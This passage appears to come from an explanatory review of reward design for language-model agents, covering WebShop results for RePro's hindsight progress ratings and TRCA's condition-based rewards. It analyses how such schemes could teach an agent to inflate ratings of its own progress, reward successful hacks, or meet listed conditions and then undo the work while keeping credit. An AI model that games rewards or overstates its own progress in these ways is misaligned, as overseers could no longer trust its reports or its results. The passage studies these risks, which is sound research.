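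A pilot on WebShop, a simulated online shop, suggests why hindsight might help. Asking for a progress estimate before each action lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the agent had only seen that a colour was available, but it treated the colour as already selected and put its progress at 80%. When the models first saw example runs with hindsight ratings, their success rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. The same runs with random ratings gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so much of the gain came from the runs themselves and the hindsight ratings added only about two points.

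On WebShop, full training with RePro raised the success rates of three sizes of Qwen model by 8.98, 11.57 and 5.82 percentage points over baseline training. The tests used 256 tasks, so each success rate has a standard error of about three points, and chance could account for much of the smallest gain.

Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't quite cover RePro, because the last progress rating doesn't return to zero. A failed run that ends with a high rating still earns some credit. The agent knows the outcome when it rates its progress, which should keep such ratings low, but because it is rating its own work, training could teach it to give higher ratings. RePro also rewards successful hacks, because it uses the real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback for this reason and expect foresight to be safer for agents much more capable than people.

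RePro can't rate a run that a developer cuts off before its outcome, so it can't solve the problem at the start of this section. It also needs some successes, because it first trains the agent on successful runs with hindsight ratings. Successes can be rare. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen model failed 96.5% of its attempts at several kinds of long task early in training. The attempts were grouped by task, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success.

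Zhang and colleagues therefore reward steps in failed runs too. Before training, a language model writes a list of conditions for each type of task, such as finding a relevant fact or completing a required operation. The agent earns credit the first time it meets each condition and loses credit for actions on a smaller list of invalid ones. On WebShop, a larger Qwen model trained this way scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher than with competing methods.

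Because the conditions don't depend on the outcome, a developer could also apply this method to runs that stop early. The agent would then learn to meet the listed conditions, whether or not meeting them leads to success. It also keeps its credit for a condition even if it later undoes the work, so a coding agent could write a working function, break it, and still keep the reward.
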